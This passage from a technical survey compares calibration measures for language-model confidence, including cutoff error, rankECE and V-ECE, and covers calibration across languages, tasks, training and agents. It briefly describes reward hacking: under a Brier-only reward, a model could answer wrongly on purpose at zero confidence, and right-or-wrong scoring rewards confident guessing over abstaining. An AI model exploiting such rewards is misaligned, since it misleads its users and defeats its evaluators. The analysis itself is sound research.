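At $c = 0.8$ this is 0.08. The two populations above give the same figure, because their squared ECEs are about 0 and 0.16, and an estimator with the same average result for both must be wrong by at least 0.08 for one of them. The formula doesn't include the number of answers, so a larger test doesn't lower this figure.

The second population is contrived, and real systems probably don't behave like it. But an estimator of ECE works only under the assumption that they don't, for example that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence.

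The problem also disappears if scores repeat often enough. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a recalibration method can guarantee a low ECE for every population only if most of its output takes a limited number of distinct values. Language models that state their confidence in a few round numbers meet this condition without recalibration, so an evaluator with enough answers at each value could measure their ECE directly.

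### When ECE overstates the loss

Even if an evaluator knew the true ECE, it could be a poor guide to what an operator would lose from miscalibration. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 40 percent chance of rain on half the days and 60 percent on the other half. It rains on 20 percent of the days in the first group and 80 percent in the second, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50 percent loses nothing from this miscalibration, because correcting the forecasts to 20 and 80 percent would not change any decision.

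Other people could lose a lot from the same forecasts. Suppose going out is worth 1 with the correct choice about the umbrella and 0 with the wrong one, while staying at home is worth 0.61 whatever the weather. The forecasts imply that going out is worth 0.6 on average, so a person who trusts them stays at home every day. Going out and making the umbrella choice the forecast favored would have been worth 0.8 on average, so the loss is 0.19 per day, almost as large as the ECE.

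Hu and Wu therefore define the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the largest loss that trusting the scores could cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, including decisions with many possible actions. In the rain example, the CDL is 0.2.

Like ECE, CDL is zero whenever the scores are perfectly calibrated, even if they don't discriminate at all, and only then.

Hu and Wu show that CDL and ECE limit each other:

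$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}.$$

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes cases close to both ends of this range. For the upper end, suppose every forecast is 0.5 but the event happens 55 percent of the time, so the ECE is 0.05. Someone who relies on the forecast and has to bet on one outcome has no reason to prefer either. If they bet on "no", they win 45 percent of the time instead of 55, a loss of 0.10, which is twice the ECE.

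For the lower end, suppose the forecasts are spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, and the event always happens 5 percentage points less often than forecast. The ECE is again 0.05, but CDL is only about 0.0025, because at any threshold only the few forecasts less than 0.05 above it lead to a wrong action. If a language model gives most of its answers the same few scores, more of its forecasts could lead to wrong actions, since a threshold could lie just below a very common score.

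If the accuracy $q(c)$ at each score is known, a simple formula gives CDL to within a factor of two. Let

$$V = \sup_{t}\; E\Bigl[(q(c)-t)^{+}\,\mathbf{1}_{c \le t} + (t-q(c))^{+}\,\mathbf{1}_{c > t}\Bigr],$$

where $x^{+}$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term covers answers that a threshold of $t$ rejects although their accuracy is above $t$. The second covers answers that it accepts although their accuracy is below $t$. CDL is then between $V$ and $2V$.

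The earlier worked example had 1,000 answers and an ECE of 0.045. If each answer's score is the mean confidence of its bin, the worst threshold is just below 0.95. It accepts 400 answers whose accuracy is only 0.90, so $V$ is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and CDL is between 0.02 and 0.04. Unlike ECE, the formula also identifies the threshold at which miscalibration does the most harm.

When scores rarely repeat, no test can show that ECE is close to zero without further assumptions. The same is true of CDL. It is at least as large as the square of ECE, so any test that showed CDL was close to zero would also show that ECE was.

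### Distance from calibration

Another approach is to ask how far the scores would have to move to become calibrated. Distance from calibration is the smallest average change that would turn the scores into perfectly calibrated ones:

$$\inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}} E\,|g - c|.$$

Here $g$ is any perfectly calibrated set of scores for the same answers. We can estimate this distance from a sample, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Small changes in the scores also change this distance only slightly, whereas they can make ECE jump.

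Rossellini and colleagues show why that is a problem for an operator with a threshold. In a version of their example, a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 750 are right and 250 are wrong. Scoring every answer 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated. Suppose the system instead scores each right answer 0.749 and each wrong answer 0.751. Moving every score by 0.001, to 0.75, would make it calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.001.

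With a threshold of 0.75, the system acts on all 250 wrong answers and none of the 750 right ones. That threshold is correct if acting on a wrong answer incurs a loss of 0.75 and failing to act on a right one incurs a loss of 0.25. The total loss is 250 × 0.75 + 750 × 0.25 = 375, or 3/8 per answer. An operator who knew what the scores meant would act only on answers scored 0.749 and lose nothing. Even an operator who ignored the scores and always acted would lose half as much, 3/16 per answer. The ECE of 0.376 does reveal the problem.

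Smooth calibration error has the same weakness. It is the largest possible value of $E[w(c)(Y-c)]$, where the weight $w(c)$ must stay between −1 and 1 and can change no faster than the score. A threshold of 0.75 separates scores of 0.749 and 0.751, but their weights can differ by at most 0.002. Smooth calibration error is within a constant factor of a slightly broader version of distance from calibration.

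Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, propose adding random noise to the scores before anyone acts on them. In the example, noise of a few hundredths would mix the right and wrong answers, so that about 75 percent of the answers near any score would be right. If the original distance from calibration is $\varepsilon$, the noisy scores have an ECE and a CDL of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method of adjusting each score separately can do better in general. Because of the square root, reducing the guaranteed limit on the loss to a tenth of its previous level requires a distance 100 times smaller.

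### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues designed cutoff calibration error for decisions that depend on whether a score is above a threshold. It is the largest net gap between outcomes and scores over any range of scores:

$$\text{cutoff error} = \sup_{\text{intervals } I}\; \Bigl|E\bigl[(Y - c)\,\mathbf{1}_{c \in I}\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

It is never larger than ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a range can cancel. An analyst can estimate it without choosing any bins:

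1. Sort the answers by score.
2. Start a running total at zero and add each answer's outcome minus its score, adding tied answers together.
3. Subtract the lowest value of the running total from the highest, and divide by the number of answers.

In the worked example, the running total starts at 0 and is 10, 5, 5, −5 and −25 after each of the five scores in turn. The highest value is 10 and the lowest is −25, so the cutoff error is 35/1,000, or 0.035, compared with an ECE of 0.045.

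Rossellini and colleagues prove that this estimate is within $(20 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)})/\sqrt{N}$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound holds for every population, but it is so loose that guaranteeing a margin of 0.05 with 95 percent probability takes about 200,000 answers. The typical error is much smaller. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated system with scores around 0.8 would have an estimated cutoff error of about 0.020 on 1,000 answers, compared with 0.032 for binned ECE with ten bins. As with ECE, an analyst can simulate random outcomes to find the range that chance would produce.

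The cutoff error also limits the decision loss, but only relative to monotone rules, under which a higher score never makes the system less willing to act. When the costs add up to 1 as they do in the previous example, using the scores as they are loses at most twice the cutoff error compared with the best monotone rule. Rossellini and colleagues argue that this is the sensible comparison because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20 and 50 percent.

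The measures were tested on a simple model fitted to 500 data points whose true probabilities followed a curve the model could not fully match. Over 100 runs, losses at a threshold of 0.35 tended to be small when ECE and cutoff error were low. Distance from calibration had a noisy and sometimes negligible relationship with the loss.

Restricting decisions to monotone rules can exclude better ones. Suppose accuracy alternates between 0.1 above and 0.1 below the score as the score rises in small steps, with 2 percent of the answers at each step. ECE is 0.10, but the errors cancel over any wide range, so the cutoff error is only about 0.002. A threshold would still give roughly the accuracy that the scores imply. But the operator could do better with a non-monotone rule that accepts answers at the underconfident steps and rejects those at the overconfident ones.

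*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects that the restriction relies on assumptions about the system's errors that are hard to verify. The paper also argues that the restriction captures only a systematic upward or downward bias and misses general overconfidence. This second claim seems too strong, because temperature scaling corrects general overconfidence and is a monotone adjustment of a single score. The first objection matters more for language models, whose accuracy could be lower at a stated 100 than at 95. The best rule might then accept answers scored 95 and reject those scored 100, which is not monotone.

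*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sample is still enough to estimate the loss when the comparison includes adjustments that go up and down, provided each crosses any given threshold only a limited number of times. The loss becomes impossible to estimate when the comparison includes every adjustment that changes gradually, because a gradual adjustment with tiny ripples around a threshold can put the answers on either side of it in almost any pattern.

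Cutoff error also matters when choosing a recalibration method. Isotonic regression brings the cutoff error towards zero as the data grow, for any population. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, has no such guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with only four distinct scores in which Platt scaling leaves the system miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

### Rounding the scores before acting

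Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can be both testable and fully actionable if users treat the scores as true probabilities. In their example, the scores are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A user picks a number $a$ and receives $1 - (a - Y)^2$, so the best choice is to repeat the score.

In any finite sample, all the scores are different, so with hindsight the user could have replaced each score with its outcome, 0 or 1, and received the full payoff of 1 every time. Each score is at least 1/3 away from its outcome, so the apparent loss is at least 1/9 per answer, however large the sample. A measure that never understates the loss must therefore be at least 1/9 on every sample, but the scores are perfectly calibrated, so a testable measure would have to approach zero.

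Their solution is to have users round the scores first, so that many answers share each rounded score and a decision rule chosen in hindsight can no longer treat every answer separately. Ordinary binning already groups answers this way. If users round each score down to the lower edge of its bin and act on the rounded score, their loss in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 is at most twice the ECE of the rounded scores. If an operator's threshold is on a bin edge, rounding down doesn't change which answers pass. The evaluator, however, has to compare each bin's accuracy with its lower edge instead of its mean confidence. With the best number of bins, the estimation error shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers.

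Bairaktari and colleagues improve on this with soft-binned calibration decision loss, or SCDL. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of scores with spacing $1/m$.
2. Round each score at random to one of the two nearest grid points, favouring the closer one so that the average stays the same.
3. Calculate a version of $V$ for the rounded scores that ignores gaps small enough for the rounding to have caused.
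4. Repeat with $m = 2, 4, 8$ and so on, take the larger of the step 3 result and $1/m$ each time, and report the smallest of these values.

The error in estimating SCDL shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of answers. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that this is close to the best possible rate. If SCDL is at most $\alpha$, a user who rounds to a matching grid loses at most $4\alpha$ compared with any way of changing the actions in hindsight. In their experiments, SCDL varied less from sample to sample than the other measures in most settings. Unlike cutoff error, it also still tracked the loss when the best correction was not monotone.

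The rounding is a serious drawback at high thresholds. For an SCDL of 0.05, the matching grid has a spacing of 1/32. A score of 0.98 is 31.36/32, so it has a 36 percent chance of being rounded up to 1 and is otherwise rounded down to 31/32. An operator with a threshold of 0.999 would act on more than a third of the answers scored 0.98. A variant that always rounds down avoids this, but any score below 1 would then become at most 31/32, so the system would almost never act.

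### Estimating ECE without bins

Two other proposals from 2026 keep ECE and try to estimate it better. Both give estimates that on average do not exceed the true ECE.

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE compares answers with neighbouring scores. The analyst sorts the answers by score and calculates

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(Y_i - c_i)(Y_{i+1} - c_{i+1}).$$

If all the scores in a range are close to 0.9 but only 70 percent of the answers are right, the outcome minus the score averages about −0.2. Neighbouring outcomes are independent, so the product of two neighbours' differences averages about 0.04, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. If the scores are calibrated, the products average zero. Squaring a single answer's difference would overestimate the squared gap on average, because the randomness in the outcome adds a positive amount.

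The result estimates squared ECE, so it is not directly comparable with an ordinary ECE. The formula above assumes that no two scores are equal, but Chatterjee and Barber also give a version for ties. The estimate is close to the true value unless the gap between confidence and accuracy fluctuates very rapidly. It can detect faster fluctuations than a binned estimate with few bins, which averages them out.

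Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE on four models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. They drew samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews and compared the results with a noise-corrected estimate from 50,000 reviews. RankECE was closer to that reference than binned estimates overall, although ten bins worked well for two of the models. The binned estimates were not corrected for noise, so the test does not show that rankECE is better than a corrected binned estimate.

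RankECE can also test for perfect calibration, but it is not the best way to detect simple overconfidence. With 1,000 answers scored around 0.8, rankECE must exceed about 0.008 to reject perfect calibration at the 5 percent level, which corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of 0.09. Overconfidence of 0.05 on every answer would add only 0.0025 to rankECE and would usually go undetected. In the same case, net overconfidence would be about four standard errors from zero.

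Its guarantee for decisions is similarly weak on small tests. The loss relative to the best monotone rule is at most $\sqrt{\text{rankECE} + 16/N}$, where rankECE is the measure's average over samples of size $N$. With 1,000 answers, this bound is about 0.13 even if rankECE is zero.

V-ECE, by Berta and colleagues, uses held-out data. The analyst divides the test answers into five parts, fits a recalibration curve $\hat g$ to four of them, and uses it on the fifth to predict whether each score is too high or too low. After each part has had its turn, the estimate of ECE is

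$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat g(c_i) - c_i\bigr)\,(Y_i - c_i).$$

Only the direction of the predicted error matters. If the curve always predicts the direction correctly, the estimate equals true ECE on average. Wherever it predicts the wrong direction, the gap is subtracted from the total. The analyst fits the curve and evaluates it on separate sets of answers, so fitting noise in the first set can't inflate the estimate.

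Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data. They replaced the real labels with random ones drawn from a fitted curve, so they knew the true calibration error. V-ECE and its variants overestimated ECE in 13 to 34 percent of trials, while most methods that fit and evaluate on the same answers did so in 69 to 98 percent. The median V-ECE estimate was 84 percent of the true value.

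However, V-ECE was statistically tied in accuracy with ordinary binned ECE using 15 equal-mass bins. Methods that fit and evaluate on the same answers were also better at ranking the eight models on each dataset. Most of the classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, so the results may differ for overconfident language models.

An estimate that tends to be too low is useful for showing that a system is miscalibrated. It is less useful for deciding that a system passes, because a low V-ECE could mean either that the system is well calibrated or that the recalibration curve did not capture its miscalibration.

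### Which measure to use

The table compares the measures for scores that rarely repeat.

| Measure | Can a sample estimate it? | What does a small value limit? |
|---|---|---|
| True ECE | not without assumptions | the loss in any decision |
| CDL | not without assumptions | the loss in any decision |
| Distance from calibration, smooth calibration error | yes | no useful limit for a user with a threshold |
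| Cutoff error | yes | the loss compared with monotone rules |
| Binned ECE | yes, but slowly | the loss in any decision, if users round to the bins |
| SCDL | yes | the loss in any decision, if users round to the grid |
| RankECE | yes | the loss compared with rules that change direction a limited number of times |
| V-ECE | yes, as a lower estimate of ECE | nothing by itself, because the true ECE may be higher |

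If a language model states its confidence in a few round numbers, an evaluator can calculate ECE and $V$ for each distinct score and doesn't need the newer measures. For scores that vary continuously, cutoff error is probably the best choice today. It takes a few lines of code, requires no bins and matches the way an operator uses a threshold. V-ECE, which has public code, is a reasonable second check for miscalibration that cancels out within a range of scores. SCDL has the strongest theory, but operators would have to change how they use the scores.

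These measures mostly treat outcomes as yes or no, which suits answers marked right or wrong. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) leaves open which measures suit models that predict other quantities.

Cutoff error is an average over all the answers, so, like ECE, it can be low even when many of the answers above a high threshold are wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 20 errors among the 100 accepted, the cutoff error is 0.00199, the same as the ECE. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a referral, the cutoff error must be below 0.0005 to guarantee that the loss per case is smaller than that of one referral. For a system with scores around 0.8, noise alone would produce a cutoff error above that level in a test of fewer than about 1.6 million answers. An operator with a high threshold would learn more from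 counting the errors above it.

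## How calibration varies across groups, tasks and conditions

A system can be perfectly calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident for some of its users. Suppose it gives every answer a confidence score of 0.8. Half the questions are in English and half are in Swahili, and it gets 95 percent of the English ones and 65 percent of the Swahili ones right. Overall accuracy is 80 percent, so ECE is 0. An operator with a threshold of 0.8 accepts every answer and expects a 20 percent error rate in both languages, but the actual rate is 5 percent in English and 35 percent in Swahili.

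More bins would not reveal the problem, because every answer has the same score. The other measures in the previous section would not reveal it either, because they also use only scores and outcomes. The evaluator has to know which language each question was in, just as hospital records were needed to show that the brain-injury model failed on patients with hypoxia.

### Multicalibration and grouping loss

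Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list:

$$E[Y \mid c,\ \text{group } g] = c \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

The groups can overlap, so a list might include Swahili questions, medical questions and Swahili medical questions. In practice, the condition has to allow some tolerance, because no finite test can show exact equality.

One way to calibrate scores within each group is to find a group and a range of scores where the gap between confidence and accuracy is too large, shift those scores by the size of the gap, and repeat. If the affected answers are a share $w$ of the total and the gap is $d$, each shift lowers the Brier score by $wd^2$. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process must end. In the example, English answers end up with a score of 0.95 and Swahili answers with 0.65. A threshold of 0.8 then accepts only the English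 answers, with an error rate of 5 percent. The drawback is that every Swahili question has to wait for a person.

Multicalibration requires a lot of data. When accuracy is near 0.8, it takes about 250 answers to estimate one group's accuracy at one level of confidence to within 5 percentage points. With ten ranges of scores and 20 separate groups, that comes to 50,000 graded answers, even if they are spread evenly across the 200 combinations. A group that asks 1 percent of the questions needs 2,500 answers, and a random sample would have to include 250,000 answers to find them. Collecting extra questions from small groups takes far fewer answers. About ten of the 200 combinations would also fall outside a 95 percent margin of error by chance, so an evaluator shouldn't treat every large gap as real.

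The method protects only the groups on the list. Grouping loss measures how much accuracy varies among answers with the same score, whatever the reason. Let $x$ be everything the evaluator has recorded about a question, and let $q(x)$ be the system's accuracy on questions with those features. Then

$$\text{grouping loss} = E\bigl[(q(x) - E[Y \mid c])^2\bigr].$$

In the example, both languages are 0.15 away from the average accuracy, so the grouping loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. It is one of three parts of the Brier score:

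$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} + \text{grouping loss} + E\bigl[q(x)(1-q(x))\bigr].$$

Here the three parts are 0, 0.0225 and 0.1375, which add up to 0.16. Using the language to correct the scores would remove the 0.0225.

Grouping loss is hard to estimate when $x$ includes many features, because few questions share all of them. An analyst can split answers with the same score by one feature, such as topic or length, and compare accuracy across the groups. This misses differences within each group, so with plenty of data it gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. With little data, noise makes the groups look more different than they are, just as noise within bins inflates ECE.

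### Confidence in other languages

Real differences between languages can be as large as the one in the example. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) studied 16 African languages and English. Its main test was AfriMMLU, which has professional translations of 500 multiple-choice exam questions. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions, and Grimbly used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was half as high.

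This could mean that the models' confidence is less informative in African languages, or just that the questions are harder for them in those languages. In English too, confidence is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones on hard questions. Grimbly measured the difficulty of each English question by how many of up to 5,226 other models got it wrong. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was only 0.54. When Grimbly limited the English set to hard questions so that its accuracy matched that in the African languages, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared.

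When Grimbly instead compared questions of equal English difficulty, between 54 and 91 percent of the gap remained, depending on how Grimbly measured difficulty and weighted the questions. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so Grimbly concludes that the comparison can't show whether the gap comes from weaker confidence or from the questions being harder to answer in those languages.

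Grimbly calculated what share of African-language questions an operator could let a model answer, starting with the most confident answers, without exceeding the model's error rate on all the English questions. The share was only 7.6 percent (95 percent interval 5.1 to 10.4), compared with 50.8 percent if confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly. Recalibrating each language separately cut ECE on the African-language questions from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the share at 7.5 percent, because it didn't change the order of the answers. These shares are optimistic because Grimbly chose each confidence threshold using the same outcomes it used to measure the error rate.

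The best source of confidence may also differ by language. In English, the models' stated confidence was about as well calibrated as their token probabilities. In the African languages, stated confidence was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for token probabilities.

Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026), in *Does System One Transfer?*, expected to find worse calibration in Indonesia's regional languages than in Indonesian. They tested Jev, the commercial labelling model from an earlier section, on the sentiment and emotion of sentences that exist in both. They had registered their predictions before opening the test data. These are the differences between the regional languages and Indonesian, where a positive number means that the regional languages did worse:

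| Test | Difference in ECE | Difference in AURC |
|---|---|---|
| NusaX, sentiment | −0.036 | +0.058 |
| NusaTranslation, sentiment | −0.020 | +0.039 |
| NusaTranslation, emotion | +0.010 (not significant) | +0.090 |

Jev's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy, so its ECE did not get clearly worse on any of the tests. Fadli and colleagues interpret the higher AURC as evidence that confidence separates right from wrong answers less well in regional languages. AURC alone can't show this, because it also rises when accuracy falls, and Jev was 37 percentage points less accurate in Buginese than on the Indonesian versions of the same sentences. An AUROC for each language would show whether confidence separates right from wrong answers less well.

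The AURC figures still matter to an operator who refers a fixed share of cases. On NusaX, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 5.8 percentage points higher in the regional languages. Fadli and colleagues had more success combining Jev with a second model. On the emotion test, Jev scored 0.629 in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every label equally, and a small classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.647. When the classifier handled the 30 percent of cases on which Jev was least confident, the combined score was 0.676, because the two models made different mistakes.

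Jev is well calibrated in Indonesia but may not be elsewhere. Fadli and colleagues cite an audit that found Jev's calibration error was three times as high in Russian as in English.

### When the questions change

Calibration can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose Swahili questions in the opening example grow from 50 to 80 percent of the total. Accuracy among answers scored 0.8 falls to 71 percent, and ECE rises from 0 to 0.09. Separate scores of 0.95 and 0.65 for the two languages would have stayed calibrated, because only the mix of questions changed. But those scores would become miscalibrated if accuracy within a language changed, for example because the company introduced billing rules the model had never seen. The operator would need new outcome data to detect this.

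Changing the task can have a much larger effect. Siddiq and colleagues asked three models to write code and then state their confidence that it was secure. One test had 100 self-contained Python tasks. The other had 125 tasks, based on real software projects, that required repairing a known vulnerability. The table includes their False Trust rate, the share of outputs that are wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.8.

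| Model | ECE, self-contained | ECE, real projects | False Trust, self-contained | False Trust, real projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.411 | 0.697 | 16.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.161 | 0.721 | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.241 | 0.734 | 9.0% | 73.9% |

The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives different ECEs for stated confidence on the self-contained tasks (0.463, 0.254 and 0.414). These would still give large increases, between 0.23 and 0.47. Many of the failures on real projects may be repairs that broke the program, which are also included in False Trust. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also well behind current models. Even so, a team that had checked confidence only on short functions would have had little warning of how often confident repairs fail.

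Calibration depended on which question the models answered about the same code. Qwen3-Coder-Next had an ECE of about 0.25 when it estimated whether its self-contained programs were secure, but 0.77 when it estimated whether they worked.

Training a separate predictor of correctness doesn't avoid the problem, because the predictor may learn something that works only on familiar questions. Yax and colleagues investigated this with the ten small models whose correlations an earlier section discussed. They compared each model's predicted accuracy with its actual accuracy and with the consistency of its answers, which they defined as

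$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. A model that gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each has a consistency of 0.88. If one of those three is the right answer, its accuracy on the question is 0.01.

On arithmetic, where the test questions were close to the training questions, predictions followed accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On science and medicine, where the test covered new topics, most models' predictions followed consistency more closely. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. Across all test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more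 closely the prediction matched consistency instead of accuracy.

A predictor like this could therefore do well on a test that resembles its training data but give high scores to false beliefs on a new topic. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, since a firmly held false belief can look the same as a true one. The models they tested were small and answered without reasoning first, so larger reasoning models might do better.

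### How later training affects calibration

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a large body of text. The usual training loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "Paris" follows a certain passage 70 percent of the time, the model minimises its average loss by giving "Paris" a probability of 0.7. A loss that rewards accurate probabilities in this way is called proper, and it encourages calibration. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, often using objectives that are not proper.

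OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that post-training can worsen calibration. On a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The original and a version further trained on example answers were both trained with proper losses, and they were better calibrated than the third. That version was also trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and it was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that the miscalibration comes from the training objective rather than from later training in general.

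The prompt format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* points out that earlier studies tested instruction-trained models only in a chat format. If a study tests the original model on plain text and the instruction-trained model in a chat, its results don't show how much of the difference in calibration comes from training.

Much recent work concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries many answers and earns 1 for each right one and 0 for each wrong one. The reward doesn't depend on confidence, so a model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared this method with supervised training on the correct answers, using 500 examples per task for each method. The table shows their results for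 Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, and XSTest, in which the model judges whether a prompt is safe. The CommonsenseQA training examples came from the same collection as the test questions, while the models tested on XSTest had trained on a different safety dataset.

| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | XSTest accuracy | XSTest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
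| None added | 80.5% | 16.8% | 83.6% | 15.5% |
| Supervised | 81.3% | 6.0% | 86.8% | 6.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 14.8% | 86.2% | 13.5% |

The model was already overconfident before reinforcement learning, which did little to reduce the problem. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the small drop in ECE to higher accuracy, as confidence stayed close to 1. Their explanation is that the model settles on an answer in its reasoning before writing the final letter. The letter only repeats that answer, so its probability is near 1 however doubtful the reasoning was. The supervised model answered without reasoning, so the two models differ in both training method and the point at which the researchers measured confidence.

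A natural remedy is to include confidence in the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes one such method, known as RLCR, in which the model states a confidence $c$ with its answer. Its reward is correctness minus a Brier penalty, $Y - (c - Y)^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The model does best by stating $c = p$, which scores $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

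The first term is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the highest possible reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right that honestly reported 60 percent confidence would average −0.24. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns of this problem and gives conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

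Training may not produce an accurate, well-calibrated model even if the reward is highest for one. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that changes to the model that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration, so their method separates the two objectives. On mathematics and coding problems, it was about as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning and had the best calibration of the methods they tested.

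Another obstacle is that a model may start out giving almost the same high confidence every time. Reinforcement learning can reward only outputs the model produces, so a model that never outputs "60 percent" won't learn when to use it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, which trains the model to use a wider range of confidence levels based on its own sampled answers. This improved calibration and discrimination in tests on 16 benchmarks.

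An ECE measured before any of these kinds of training does not apply afterwards, even if the model's name stays the same. An operator who fine-tunes a model needs to measure its calibration again.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

Training and testing also affect whether a model answers at all. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces overconfidence partly to right-or-wrong scoring, which rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn zero, even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

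Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of abstaining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. The rate is 100 percent for a model that makes mistakes and never abstains, and 0 percent for a model that abstains on every question it would have got wrong.

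The calculation of this rate doesn't use confidence scores, so the rate is not a calibration error. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions, getting 60 right with a confidence of 1 and 40 wrong with a confidence of 0. Its guessing rate is 100 percent, but its ECE is 0. Another model gets 60 right and one wrong, and abstains on 39, so its guessing rate is 2.5 percent. If it gives all 61 answers a confidence of 0.5, its ECE on those answers is 0.48.

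The guessing rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, so a model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses on 60 percent of the rest makes six mistakes, while one that gets 50 right and guesses on 20 percent of the rest makes ten. To work out how many wrong answers users will receive, an operator also needs the accuracy and the abstention rate. A low guessing rate does suggest that a model can abstain without an external confidence threshold, at least on questions like those in the test.

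### Agents that work in many steps

An agent carries out a task in a series of steps, such as searching the web, reading a page and running a program. Its confidence in the next step can be very different from its chance of completing the task. If a task needs 20 independent steps and each has a 0.99 chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Every step would pass a threshold of 0.9, but the task would fail about 18 percent of the time.

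Multiplying the scores works only if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, so a score of 0.5 is calibrated for both. If they always succeed together, the task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds only when the other fails, the task never succeeds. The product is 0.25 in both cases. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

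$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Lin and colleagues measured how correctness at one step depends on correctness at others in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. They counted a step as correct if it didn't increase the agent's distance from its goal, as calculated by a built-in planner. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts. Multiplying the accuracies of the first 20 steps gave a 0.49 chance of getting all 20 right, but the actual chance was 0.62. The product was too low because correct steps tended to occur in the same runs.

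In the 201 runs with at least one wrong step, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through on average, and the agent's mean confidence in it was 0.86. In 60 percent of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10 percent of the runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps spent undoing mistakes, though harder chores probably also lead to more mistakes.

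An operator could instead ask the agent at every step how likely it is to complete the whole task. Lin and colleagues did this in ALFWorld and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The table shows mean stated confidence minus the success rate, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Agent and test | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 |
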